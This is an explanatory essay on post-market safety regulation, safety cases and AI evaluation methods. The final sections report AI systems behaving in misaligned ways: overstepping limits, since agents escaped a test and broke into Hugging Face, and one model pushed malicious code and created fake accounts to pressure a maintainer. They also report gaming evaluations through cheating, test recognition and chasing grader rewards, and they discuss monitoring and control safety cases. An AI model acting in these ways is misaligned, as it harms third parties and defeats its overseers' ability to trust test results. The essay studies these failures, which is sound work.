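In 2004 an airbag ruptured in a Honda Accord in Alabama, and Honda and Takata treated it as an isolated fault. Honda learned of three more ruptures in 2007 and recalled about 4,000 cars in November 2008. The following May, 18-year-old Ashley Parham died in Oklahoma when the airbag in her 2001 Accord, which was not part of that recall, burst in a minor collision. Honda recalled about 440,000 more cars that summer. NHTSA asked why the first recall had been so small, then closed its inquiry in 2010 because it saw too little evidence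 that Honda had acted late.

Other carmakers began recalling Takata airbags in 2013, at first often only in humid regions. Under pressure from NHTSA, Takata declared its inflators defective in May 2015, 11 years after the rupture in Alabama. It estimated at the time that the defective inflators were in nearly 34 million US vehicles. The US recalls eventually covered about 67 million inflators, and the ruptures have killed at least 28 people in the country.

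NHTSA's information had been poor throughout. Carmakers must regularly tell the agency how many death and injury claims they receive, and in 2014 Honda admitted leaving out 1,729 claims over 11 years. Takata pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017 for giving carmakers false test data. An agency that learns about defects mainly from companies will learn late if the companies hide them, and it has few ways to tell whether defects are being hidden or don't exist.

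Recalled cars can also go unrepaired for years. Takata could not make replacement inflators fast enough, and some owners received a temporary one of the same type and had to return for another. Millions of recalled inflators were still in cars a decade after the first large recalls. In ordinary US recalls, owners leave roughly a quarter to a third of the vehicles unrepaired. Federal law bars dealers from selling a new car with an outstanding recall but generally lets them sell a used one. Makers avoid much of this difficulty when they can install a software fix remotely, and Waymo did not have to persuade thousands of owners to visit a garage.

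NHTSA also collects reports of crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. In June 2025 it extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five, and stopped requiring reports of some less serious crashes involving driver assistance. This reduces companies' paperwork, but a new fault may first appear in the less serious crashes.

### Reports, studies and recalls for medical devices

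The maker of a medical device has 30 days to tell the FDA that the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals must report deaths too. In a 2025 study, Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined 4.4 million manufacturers' reports from late 2019 to 2022 and found that 71 percent arrived within 30 days. About 14 percent arrived late, including 9 percent that arrived more than six months after the maker learned of the event. The rest had missing or unusable dates.

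Many events never reach the FDA. In June 2021 Philips recalled millions of breathing machines, mostly for people with sleep apnoea, because foam inside them could break down into particles that users might inhale. In the ten years before the recall, Philips had sent the FDA 30 reports that it linked to the foam. By the end of 2023 the agency had received more than 116,000 reports, which mentioned 561 deaths. Neither number measures the harm. Thirty is surely too low, but the later count may include illnesses that the device did not cause, because publicity and lawsuits prompt people to report them and few doctors could say whether foam gave a particular patient cancer.

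When reports are inconclusive, the FDA can order the makers of certain higher-risk devices to conduct a study. It did this for surgical mesh implanted through the vagina to treat prolapse, in which pelvic organs slip out of place. The FDA had cleared the first of these products in 2002 because it was similar to older mesh. In 2012, after reports of pain and of mesh wearing through tissue, it ordered 34 manufacturers to study their products, and most stopped selling them instead. In 2016 it moved the mesh into the highest-risk class, which required the remaining makers to apply for full approval. In April 2019, 17 years after clearing the first product, it found their evidence inadequate and ordered the last two makers to stop selling the mesh.

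The FDA can order a recall if a medical device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, but it rarely needs to because companies nearly always act voluntarily. The company also writes the first account of the problem. Hospitals used to have to wait while the FDA reviewed that account before publishing a warning. In September 2025 the FDA extended its early alert programme to all devices. It now issues an alert when it learns of a potentially serious recall, before it has finished its own assessment.

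### Accident investigators and regulators

It is awkward for an agency to investigate the failure of a product it approved, because it may have to report that its own staff made a mistake. The FAA office that reviewed its own certification of the 737 MAX between the two crashes was in this position. Congress had recognised the problem by 1975, when it separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. The NTSB does not certify aircraft or punish companies, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. The US has no comparable investigator for medical devices.

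The NTSB still needs help from the companies it investigates, which have the drawings and the engineers. Boeing, UPS and the FAA are all formal parties to the Louisville investigation. At the hearing in May 2026, Boeing's witness could not always explain the company's earlier decisions because Boeing no longer had the records. The board limits the parties' influence by questioning them in public and writing the conclusions itself, but this cannot replace missing records.

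An accident investigator's findings can change a standard when an accident disproves an assumption behind it. In July 1996 a Boeing 747 exploded near New York, killing all 230 people on board. The NTSB concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had ignited, most likely because of a short circuit. The rules had allowed flammable vapour in the tank and relied on designers to keep sparks out. The board recommended reducing the vapour as well, and in 2008 the FAA required this for many airliners.

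The FAA does not have to adopt the NTSB's recommendations. It has to show that the cost of a new rule is acceptable, and when the National Research Council studied the process in 1998, the FAA did this by valuing each life saved at $2.7 million. The NTSB does not have to apply such a test, so the two will inevitably disagree at times, and the FAA is not always wrong to reject a recommendation.

The January 2025 collision of an airliner and an Army helicopter over Washington, which killed 67 people, led to such a disagreement. The NTSB made 50 recommendations, and in 2026 it called the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 "unacceptable", according to AVweb's *NTSB*. One of the disputed recommendations would require aircraft to carry equipment that receives the positions of nearby traffic and warns the crew. In the board's simulations, this equipment could have alerted the airliner's pilots 59 seconds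 before impact. The board had recommended it before, and its chair, Jennifer Homendy, asked how many more decades the board would have to keep recommending it.

### When regulators can afford to learn from accidents

Correcting a product after approval works only if people can see the harm, trace it to the product, and learn from the first cases before the total becomes intolerable. Airliner crashes meet the first two conditions unusually well because they are hard to miss and investigators can usually recover the wreckage and flight recorders. Injuries from Takata's airbags were harder to trace. In 2014, police in Florida at first investigated one woman's death as a possible murder because the cuts in her neck looked like stab wounds. Users of the Philips machines may never learn whether the foam harmed them. Laws that require AI developers to report incidents face the same difficulty when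 the harm is a bad decision that nobody connects to a model.

The third condition depends on how failures are spread over time. Takata's inflators burst one by one over many years, so even a badly delayed recall prevented most of the deaths they could have caused. If a defect makes every copy of a product fail in response to the same event, the first report may arrive after most of the damage is done. The A320 software came closer to this kind of failure, since one burst of solar radiation can reach many aircraft at once. Regulators had a month to respond because the first known case was a single aircraft whose crew landed it safely.

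## Safety cases as a supplement to compliance

When a product's first failure could be a disaster, people need good reasons to believe it is safe before they use it. In some industries, the maker has to set out those reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. A maker shows compliance by checking the product against each requirement in a standard, but it writes a safety case by starting from the ways the product could hurt people and explaining why each is unlikely enough. Compliance can be part of the evidence, but the maker also has to look for hazards that the standard omits.

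Safety cases became well known through Britain's response to the explosion and fire that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in July 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and the government made this compulsory in the early 1990s.

### One hazard of a driverless taxi

A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) add the defeater, a recorded doubt about any part of the case. Before the case is finished, its writers must refute each defeater or accept it as a residual risk. They keep the refuted defeaters on file so a reviewer with the same doubt can find the answer.

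Suppose a company runs driverless taxis in one city and worries that a taxi will drive past a stopped school bus and hit a child crossing the road. It claims that this will happen in no more than one in 10 million encounters with a stopped bus. The argument multiplies three estimates:

1. A taxi fails to stop for the bus in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters. The evidence is 3,000 encounters during test driving without a failure, which supports that limit by the rule of three.
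2. When a taxi does pass a bus, a child is in its path at most 1 time in 100, according to video from the city's buses.
3. The taxi then fails to brake for the child at most 1 time in 100. The evidence is 300 trials with a child-sized dummy, again without a failure.

The result is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷, or one in 10 million. If the fleet meets 2,000 stopped buses a day, a taxi would hit a child about once every 14 years. The company and its regulator still have to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

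The label stating that the taxi meets every federal safety standard is useful evidence that its brakes work, but not that its software recognises a school bus.

A reviewer might then object that low sun could dazzle the cameras, so that the taxi misses both the bus's flashing lights and the child. The two failures would not be independent, and if every taxi that missed a bus also missed the child, the rate would be 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, or about seven children a year. The company could refute this defeater by repeating the trials in low sun. If the taxis failed, it could add a sensor that does not depend on daylight or keep the taxis away from schools when the sun is low.

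Another defeater is that the company updated the software after the test drives. Bloomfield and Rushby separate what a team measured from the useful claim it wants to make, and expect the safety case to justify the step from one to the other. The company measured how an older version behaved at 3,000 buses, so its case must give a reason to think the new version will behave the same way at the buses it encounters next year.

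### ISO 21448 and UL 4600

A camera dazzled by bright light has not malfunctioned, so ISO 26262 does not cover the hazard. Hobbs (2015) notes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that the standard requires a safety case. However, that safety case only has to address malfunctions. This scope was enough when a driver watched the road and the electronics only carried out commands, but an automated car also has to interpret what its sensors detect.

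In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the human supervisor was looking at a phone.

ISO 21448, published in preliminary form in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022, deals with such failures. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, including low sun and foreseeable misuse by the driver. They reduce the risk in known dangerous situations, then search for unknown ones by driving and simulation. Nobody can list the situations that remain unknown, so the team has to justify its decision to stop searching.

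UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, covers the whole safety case for a product that operates without human supervision. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for driving. The maker must also measure whether the case's assumptions hold in service. If the taxis drove past ten of the first 1,000 buses they met, the company would know that its limit of 1 in 1,000 was wrong, even if no child had been hurt. The long lists make it harder to forget a hazard, though a hurried team could still tick off items without examining them properly.

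### Adoption in driving rules by 2026

The United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case, in which the maker must show that its system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. An authority reviews the argument. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the drafting group's co-chair told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

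Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two versions of the rules. The first is a regulation that binds the countries that apply it, which are expected to include the European Union and Japan. These countries recognise each other's approvals, so a weak safety case that one lenient authority accepts could be valid in many countries. The second is a template for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, which each decide whether to put it into national law.

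Since 2022, the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles have supplemented tests with the maker's own documentation that the system is free of unreasonable risk. In July 2026, China published a mandatory national standard that applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027. China's representative had said in January that the country's rules built on the UN template and added more detail, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

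The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026. U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would bar companies from selling an automated vehicle without a safety case. The case would have to explain, among other things, how the vehicle responds to school buses and emergency workers. A House panel advanced the bill five days after it was introduced, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

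Under the bill, the maker would show its safety case to the regulator only on request. Smart Cities Dive reported that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called this "problematic" at a hearing. He has a point, because a maker that expects nobody to read its safety case has little reason to look for flaws in it. The bill would also let the regulator set "objective content requirements" for safety cases. An official can check objectively that a case contains a hazard analysis, but must use judgement to decide whether the analysis is any good.

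### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that could reach about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to and had no automatic fire suppression. Fuel could have reached that pipe at any time since the aircraft's early modifications, decades before.

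The Nimrod had a recently completed safety case that described it as safe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had written the safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. His 2009 report, *The Nimrod Review*, found that the safety case was riddled with errors and had missed the main dangers. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that 40 percent of the risks had not been properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

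According to the review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the people who wrote the safety case already widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was evidence of safety, but it came from when the aircraft were younger. By 2006 the fleet was ageing, and the air force was flying it harder.

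The mechanics at the Nimrods' home base knew most about the leaks, but nobody there had helped to write the case and few people there knew it existed. The review found that BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the work was complete, and that QinetiQ, the independent checker, signed it off without reading the reports.

Haddon-Cave concluded that military safety cases had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Consultants wrote long documents that gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process but not whether the argument was right. Lord Cullen, whose Piper Alpha report had done much to spread safety cases, had heard similar complaints from the railways when he investigated a 1999 train crash in London. Rail operators were writing safety cases mainly to satisfy the regulations, even though safety cases were meant to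 make up for the limits of compliance.

Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases. He recommended making them short, writing them in-house with help from crews and mechanics, and calling them "risk cases". The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the UK MAA, the military aviation regulator the government set up in response. The new name would have been an easy improvement, since people can misread "safety case" the same way they misread a compliance mark.

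### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, believes the method itself encourages such failures. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that it invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will collect reasons why it is, and may explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather they try to show that it is unsafe.

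Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* recounts that this claim attracted attention in the American debate after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any rules. The Deepwater Horizon was working in US waters, where no law required a safety case.

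The criticism that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias is harder to answer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases against some other criticisms but accept that this one is credible. Hobbs goes further, citing research indicating that it is extremely difficult, if not impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias.

One way to counter bias in a safety case is to require a search for contrary evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend defeaters for this reason, and suggest that somebody also write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. They would judge each piece of evidence by asking whether it would look different if the claim were false. Suppose an engineer thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe system passes a certain test 99 percent of the time, and an unsafe one passes 90 percent of the time. After a pass, the engineer should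 think the chance that the system is safe is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or about 52 percent. If an unsafe system would pass only 10 percent of the time, the chance after a pass would be about 91 percent. A biased team is likely to count a pass on either test as strong support.

A team can also write weak defeaters that it knows it can refute, so the other common response is independent challenge. The Nimrod had a nominally independent adviser, but a challenger has to read the case and talk to the people who operate the system, and should be able to report a serious flaw without losing the customer. There is still little evidence that any of these methods reduces bias in practice, but they at least give a reviewer something definite to check.

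### Safety cases for AI

AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have adapted safety cases to AI since 2024. The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it is not capable enough to cause the harm. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published 16 tests of the skills a model would need to deceive its developers and secretly work against them. They argued that a model that fails the tests is almost certainly unable to do severe harm that way, and found no cause for concern in the models they tested.

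That argument holds only until a more capable model arrives. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would give significant help to someone making biological or similar weapons, so it added stronger safeguards. A developer must then argue that the safeguards work. The same month, Joshua Clymer and colleagues, some of them from the institute, published an example of such an argument. Testers estimate how much effort it takes to get round the safeguards, and the developer uses that figure to estimate how many would-be attackers would give up.

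Other safety cases cover the possibility that the model itself is the attacker. In January 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues, from the institute and the research group Redwood Research, sketched a case for an AI agent that works inside the company that built it and might steal sensitive data. Testers build a version of the agent that tries to steal data in a copy of its workplace, and check whether the company's monitoring stops it. The case holds only if the testers get the model to try as hard and as skilfully as the real agent could, the monitoring works at least as well in real use as in the test, and the developer is cautious in estimating the real risk from the results.

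In May 2025, Marie Buhl and three colleagues at the institute sketched a more ambitious safety case, for an AI research agent that might sabotage its own work. They argue that training the agent through debates could make it mostly honest, and that the remaining errors could be tolerable in its work. They also list open research problems that would have to be solved before a developer could rely on the argument.

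Those last two cases concern hypothetical systems, but in October 2025 Anthropic published a report on whether its deployed models might sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against its wishes in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not completely negligible. Like BAE Systems, it was assessing its own product, but METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the report and published its disagreements with parts of the reasoning, though it agreed with the conclusion. Anthropic published a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026.

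All of these arguments depend on test results holding in real use, which is doubtful if a model can recognise a test. Bloomfield and Rushby think present methods, such as having testers attack a model, give "very low confidence". Engineers can assure conventional software because they understand how it works, but nobody understands a large trained model that well. The National Academies conclude that existing methods of mathematical verification do not scale well enough to give meaningful safety guarantees for such models.

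Their remedy is to rely less on the model. A simpler component, which they call a guard, would check the model's actions and block dangerous ones, much as a protection system can shut down a reactor without modelling everything in the core. They object to retraining a model to fix its own faults, which they compare to leaving a fox in charge of the henhouse. A guard works well where a dangerous action is easy to recognise, such as a forbidden payment. A guard that recognises subtly bad medical advice or sabotaged research is much harder to build, and using another large trained model as the guard brings back the original problem.

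Bloomfield and Rushby also object to developers trying to assure a model with no particular use in mind. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and examines software only as part of them, because the hazards depend on what the software controls. They attribute modern aircraft accidents involving software to missed hazards and bad requirements, as with MCAS, rather than to coding errors. If AI follows the same pattern, more testing of the model will miss many of the worst problems.

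In a later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) urge engineers to aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' records would then need a safety case for that task, covering what happens when a summary leaves out an allergy and who would notice. The model's developer could supply some of the evidence, but only people who know the hospital could write the rest. This approach helps less with dangers that arise before deployment, such as theft of the model or sabotage inside the developer's company. The developer has to write the safety case for those itself.

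## What AI evaluations measure and what evaluators say a result means

Most of the evidence that an AI system is safe comes from evaluations. An evaluation usually produces a single number, such as the share of questions a model answered correctly or the share of harmful requests it refused. That number depends heavily on how the tester set up the evaluation, so two competent testers can report quite different scores for the same model and both be right about what they measured.

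### From a question to a score

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could coach a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, describes most of the process, which goes roughly like this:

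1. The tester defines the skill, here finding mistakes in a laboratory protocol, and records what the definition leaves out, such as the novice's skill with the equipment.
2. The tester chooses questions that require the skill, and checks that they are neither too easy nor too hard and that the model is unlikely to have seen them in training.
3. The tester settles the wording of the prompts, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the computing budget.
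4. In trial runs, the tester adjusts these settings to get the model's best performance. Evaluators call this elicitation.
5. The model answers the questions and a grader marks the answers. For open-ended questions the grader is often another language model, which follows a marking scheme written by experts. The tester compares a sample of its marks with human ones.
6. The tester averages the marks and estimates how uncertain the average is.

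An agent evaluation gives the model a task that takes many steps instead of questions. In a "capture the flag" test, for example, the model has to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. A behaviour evaluation uses a similar procedure but measures what a model tends to do, such as how often it exceeds its permissions, rather than what it can do.

A low score on a test of a dangerous skill is reassuring, so poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) acknowledged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out nearly everything a determined user could. Testers can also overstate a skill if they tune the elicitation settings on the same questions that count towards the score, so the institute keeps separate questions for tuning.

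### Prompts, attempts and safeguards

Small changes to a prompt can change a model's score a lot. *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024), an essay by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, cites a study in which subtle formatting changes moved the accuracy of some open models by up to 76 percentage points. Even relabelling the answer options from (A) to (1) could change a score by about 5 points. In late 2023, whether Google's Gemini Ultra or OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher on a widely used knowledge test depended on whether testers used each model's most common answer out of 32 or a different prompting method.

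The number of attempts also affects what a result means. If a model solves a task on one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 65 percent chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts. The 65 percent figure is relevant to misuse by a hacker, who can keep trying, while the 10 percent figure is relevant to a company that lets an agent pay its invoices, since the agent needs to get each payment right the first time.

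Testers also limit how much computing power an agent may use on a task. UK AISI reported in 2026 that raising those limits changes how capable an agent appears, how hard a task it can solve, and how fast the best models seem to be improving. A low score on a hacking test may therefore mean only that the tester allowed the agent less computing power than an attacker would use.

Finally, the tester has to decide whether to leave on the filters and other safeguards that developers add to the models they release. Anthropic describes running cybersecurity evaluations without them as standard practice. Testing without safeguards estimates what the model could do for someone who got around them, while testing with them is closer to showing what an ordinary customer could get from it. A company that publishes only results with safeguards on has not shown what happens when they fail.

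### What government evaluators claim for their results

In 2024 UK AISI judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a particular system is safe. It still thought them useful for checking companies' claims and finding weaknesses that developers could fix. It warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, and used such tests mainly to decide which models needed weeks of attention from human experts.

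The UK AI Security Institute now tests many leading models before release but does not approve or ban them, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* (August 2026). When the institute summarised two years of its testing in December 2025, the UK government stressed that the results came from controlled tests and did not assess real-world risks.

The July 2026 guide from the international network also does not cover how to interpret results, or how to test agents, safeguards or how models tend to behave. Ten governments and bodies have agreed on good practice for automated tests of what models can do, which is probably the easiest part of evaluation. Methods still differ between countries, and Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of standardisation between the UK institute and its US counterpart.

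That counterpart, a centre within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has been working on its own guidance. Three NIST documents from 2026 cover different parts of the process.

AI 800-2 is about automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can grade. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it explains how to define an objective, choose a benchmark, run the test, and analyse and report the results. NIST released AI 800-2 as a draft in January and took comments until the end of March. The international network's guide still linked to the draft in July.

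AI 800-3, which NIST published in February as a finished report, covers the statistics. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* explains its main distinction, between a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions they might have come from. Suppose a model always answers the same 160 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly. It will score 80 percent every time, so its accuracy on the benchmark is known exactly. But if the 200 questions are a random sample of a wider set, the standard error for that set is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the model's accuracy on the wider set is therefore about 74 to 86 percent.

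A rival model that always scored 82 percent would be better on the benchmark, but perhaps not on the wider set of questions. NIST found this pattern in some real pairs of models. Even the wider set contains only questions like those in the benchmark, and customers may ask different kinds of questions.

AI 200-2 is for organisations that want to build their own assessments. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it describes a four-stage method for designing a series of test "events" around what the organisation needs to know. A hospital could use the method to test a model on patient records like its own instead of relying on a general medical exam. AI 200-2 was also a draft, open for comment until 6 October 2026.

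None of the three sets a score that a model must reach, which is sensible because an acceptable score depends on what people will use the model for and how much harm a mistake would do. A company that advertises its use of NIST's methods is therefore only describing how it measured its model, but buyers could easily take the agency's name as an endorsement of the result.

NIST has also started to address the problem of developers knowing tests in advance. In July 2026 it launched a programme that evaluates models on secret data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, although the model might still detect from a question's style that it is being tested.

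### When a model is right only some of the time

An average score may not show whether a model fails the same tasks every time or different ones. NIST compared two sets of reasoning problems, and a group of models averaged about 83 percent on each. The models' results on repeated attempts at the same question were more consistent when the question was about a simple table than when it was about whether an argument was valid.

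Suppose two agents each try a large number of tasks five times. One always succeeds on the same 70 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest. The other has a 70 percent chance of success on every attempt at every task.

| | Share of all attempts that succeed | Tasks done right all five times | Tasks done right at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Erratic agent | 70% | 17% | 99.8% |

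A developer could truthfully report the erratic agent's score as 17, 70 or 99.8 percent. The steady agent is much easier to use safely, because a company can find the tasks the agent fails on and give them to someone else.

Researchers at Princeton tested how reliably 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic performed. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, rearranged the data, and introduced faults such as a service that stopped responding. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that agents often coped with the faults but could fail when an instruction was worded differently. Agents frequently got different results when they repeated a task. Most could not identify which tasks they would get wrong, so a company could not rely on them to ask for help. Between early 2024 and late 2025, new models became steadily more accurate,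 but their overall reliability improved only slightly.

The Princeton researchers also object that an accuracy score counts every failure equally, whether the agent used the wrong format or deleted a company's database. By reading full records of what agents did in a simulated customer service job, they found that the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. They call their findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks. Some of the apparent unreliability came from the tests. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors, nearly every agent's predictions of its own success improved.

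A model can score close to 100 percent on a test and still be inconsistent. Suppose a model answers 97 of 100 easy questions correctly on a single try, but gets only 85 right every time when the tester repeats and rewords each question. Someone who saw only the single-try score would expect trouble with 3 questions, when the model is unreliable on 15.

### Models that recognise or exploit a test

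Repeating a test reveals inconsistency, but it does not help if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to behave differently in tests, but a language model can recognise a test without being programmed to, because contrived scenarios and fake company names look unlike ordinary work. Apollo Research reported in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often knew when it was in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In November 2026, OpenAI reported more signs than before that its model GPT-6.2 Astra knew it was being evaluated, in the system card describing its tests of the model.

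Evaluation awareness can make a test result badly wrong even if the model has only a slight tendency to misbehave. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of cases when it believes the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. It suspects a test in 90 percent of evaluation cases and in 10 percent of ordinary ones. It will then misbehave in 0.2 percent of evaluation cases and 1.8 percent of ordinary ones, which is nine times as often. It would have about a 55 percent chance of completing 300 evaluation cases without misbehaving.

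Testers try to make scenarios more realistic, but hiding a test from a capable agent is difficult. In April 2026 UK AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the institute and one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Models also cheat on evaluations, so a high score may reflect skill at finding the answers rather than skill at the task. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking skills. That month, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated the break-in and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

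The same month, UK AISI also had a serious incident while testing Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a capture-the-flag task. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this attempt caused no real-world harm. A count of captured flags would not have revealed any of this behaviour, because the test was designed to measure whether the model could hack a target, not whether it would attack others in the process.

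In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations to find out why the model had acted this way. They gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it carry on or asked it whether the attack would be harmful. In some versions they added that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not lower the rate of attacks (The Indian Express, *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*).

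In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A questionnaire about right and wrong would therefore have given it a good mark for a situation in which it attacked. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

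Evaluation awareness thus makes bad results, as well as good ones, harder to interpret. A developer could dismiss an attack in a simulation by pointing out that the model thought nobody was real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence anyway. The original incident supports their advice, because Mythos 5 had wrongly reasoned then, too, that its targets were simulated.

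Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's simulations, but they also said more often that they were being tested. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In research published in July 2026, Apollo found that the kind of training developers use on their released models makes them more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. A model that shows less misbehaviour in tests could therefore only have become better at guessing what the grader rewards.

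Evaluators and developers have responded partly by relying less on models' good behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it restricts what its models can reach and monitors them. In October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices for handling agents that act without instructions during training or evaluation. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the agencies tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the controls around them.

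### Should evaluations count as standards?

Apollo's 2024 essay treats these weaknesses as signs of a young science. It compares AI evaluation to aviation. Aviation began with pioneers trying to stay in the air, then relied for decades on informal agreement about good practice, and developed detailed rules backed by statistics after about 1960. A mature field of AI evaluation would be "ready for law", with agreed methods and a defined consequence for each result. Evaluators could then say, for example, that a bad outcome happens less than once in 10,000 normal uses.

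A computer could easily run the 30,000 or so cases that the rule of three requires for such a claim, but the cases must also resemble normal use, and nobody can list the normal uses of a general-purpose model. The comparison with aviation also slightly overstates how reliable aviation's safety checks are, since the 737 MAX went through a mature system of tests and analysis before its two fatal crashes. Apollo itself now wants outsiders to assess how developers train their models, which could provide evidence that doesn't depend on how a finished model behaves in a test.

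In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) also hope for a mature science but doubt that more benchmarks will produce one. They argue that today's benchmarks, leaderboards and audits cannot provide assurances about how a system will perform in different fields or for different groups of users. By the end of 2023, fewer than 6 percent of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with it. Weidinger and colleagues propose checking test results against what happens after release. For instance, if users often misunderstand the working code a model writes, later tests should also measure how readable the code is.

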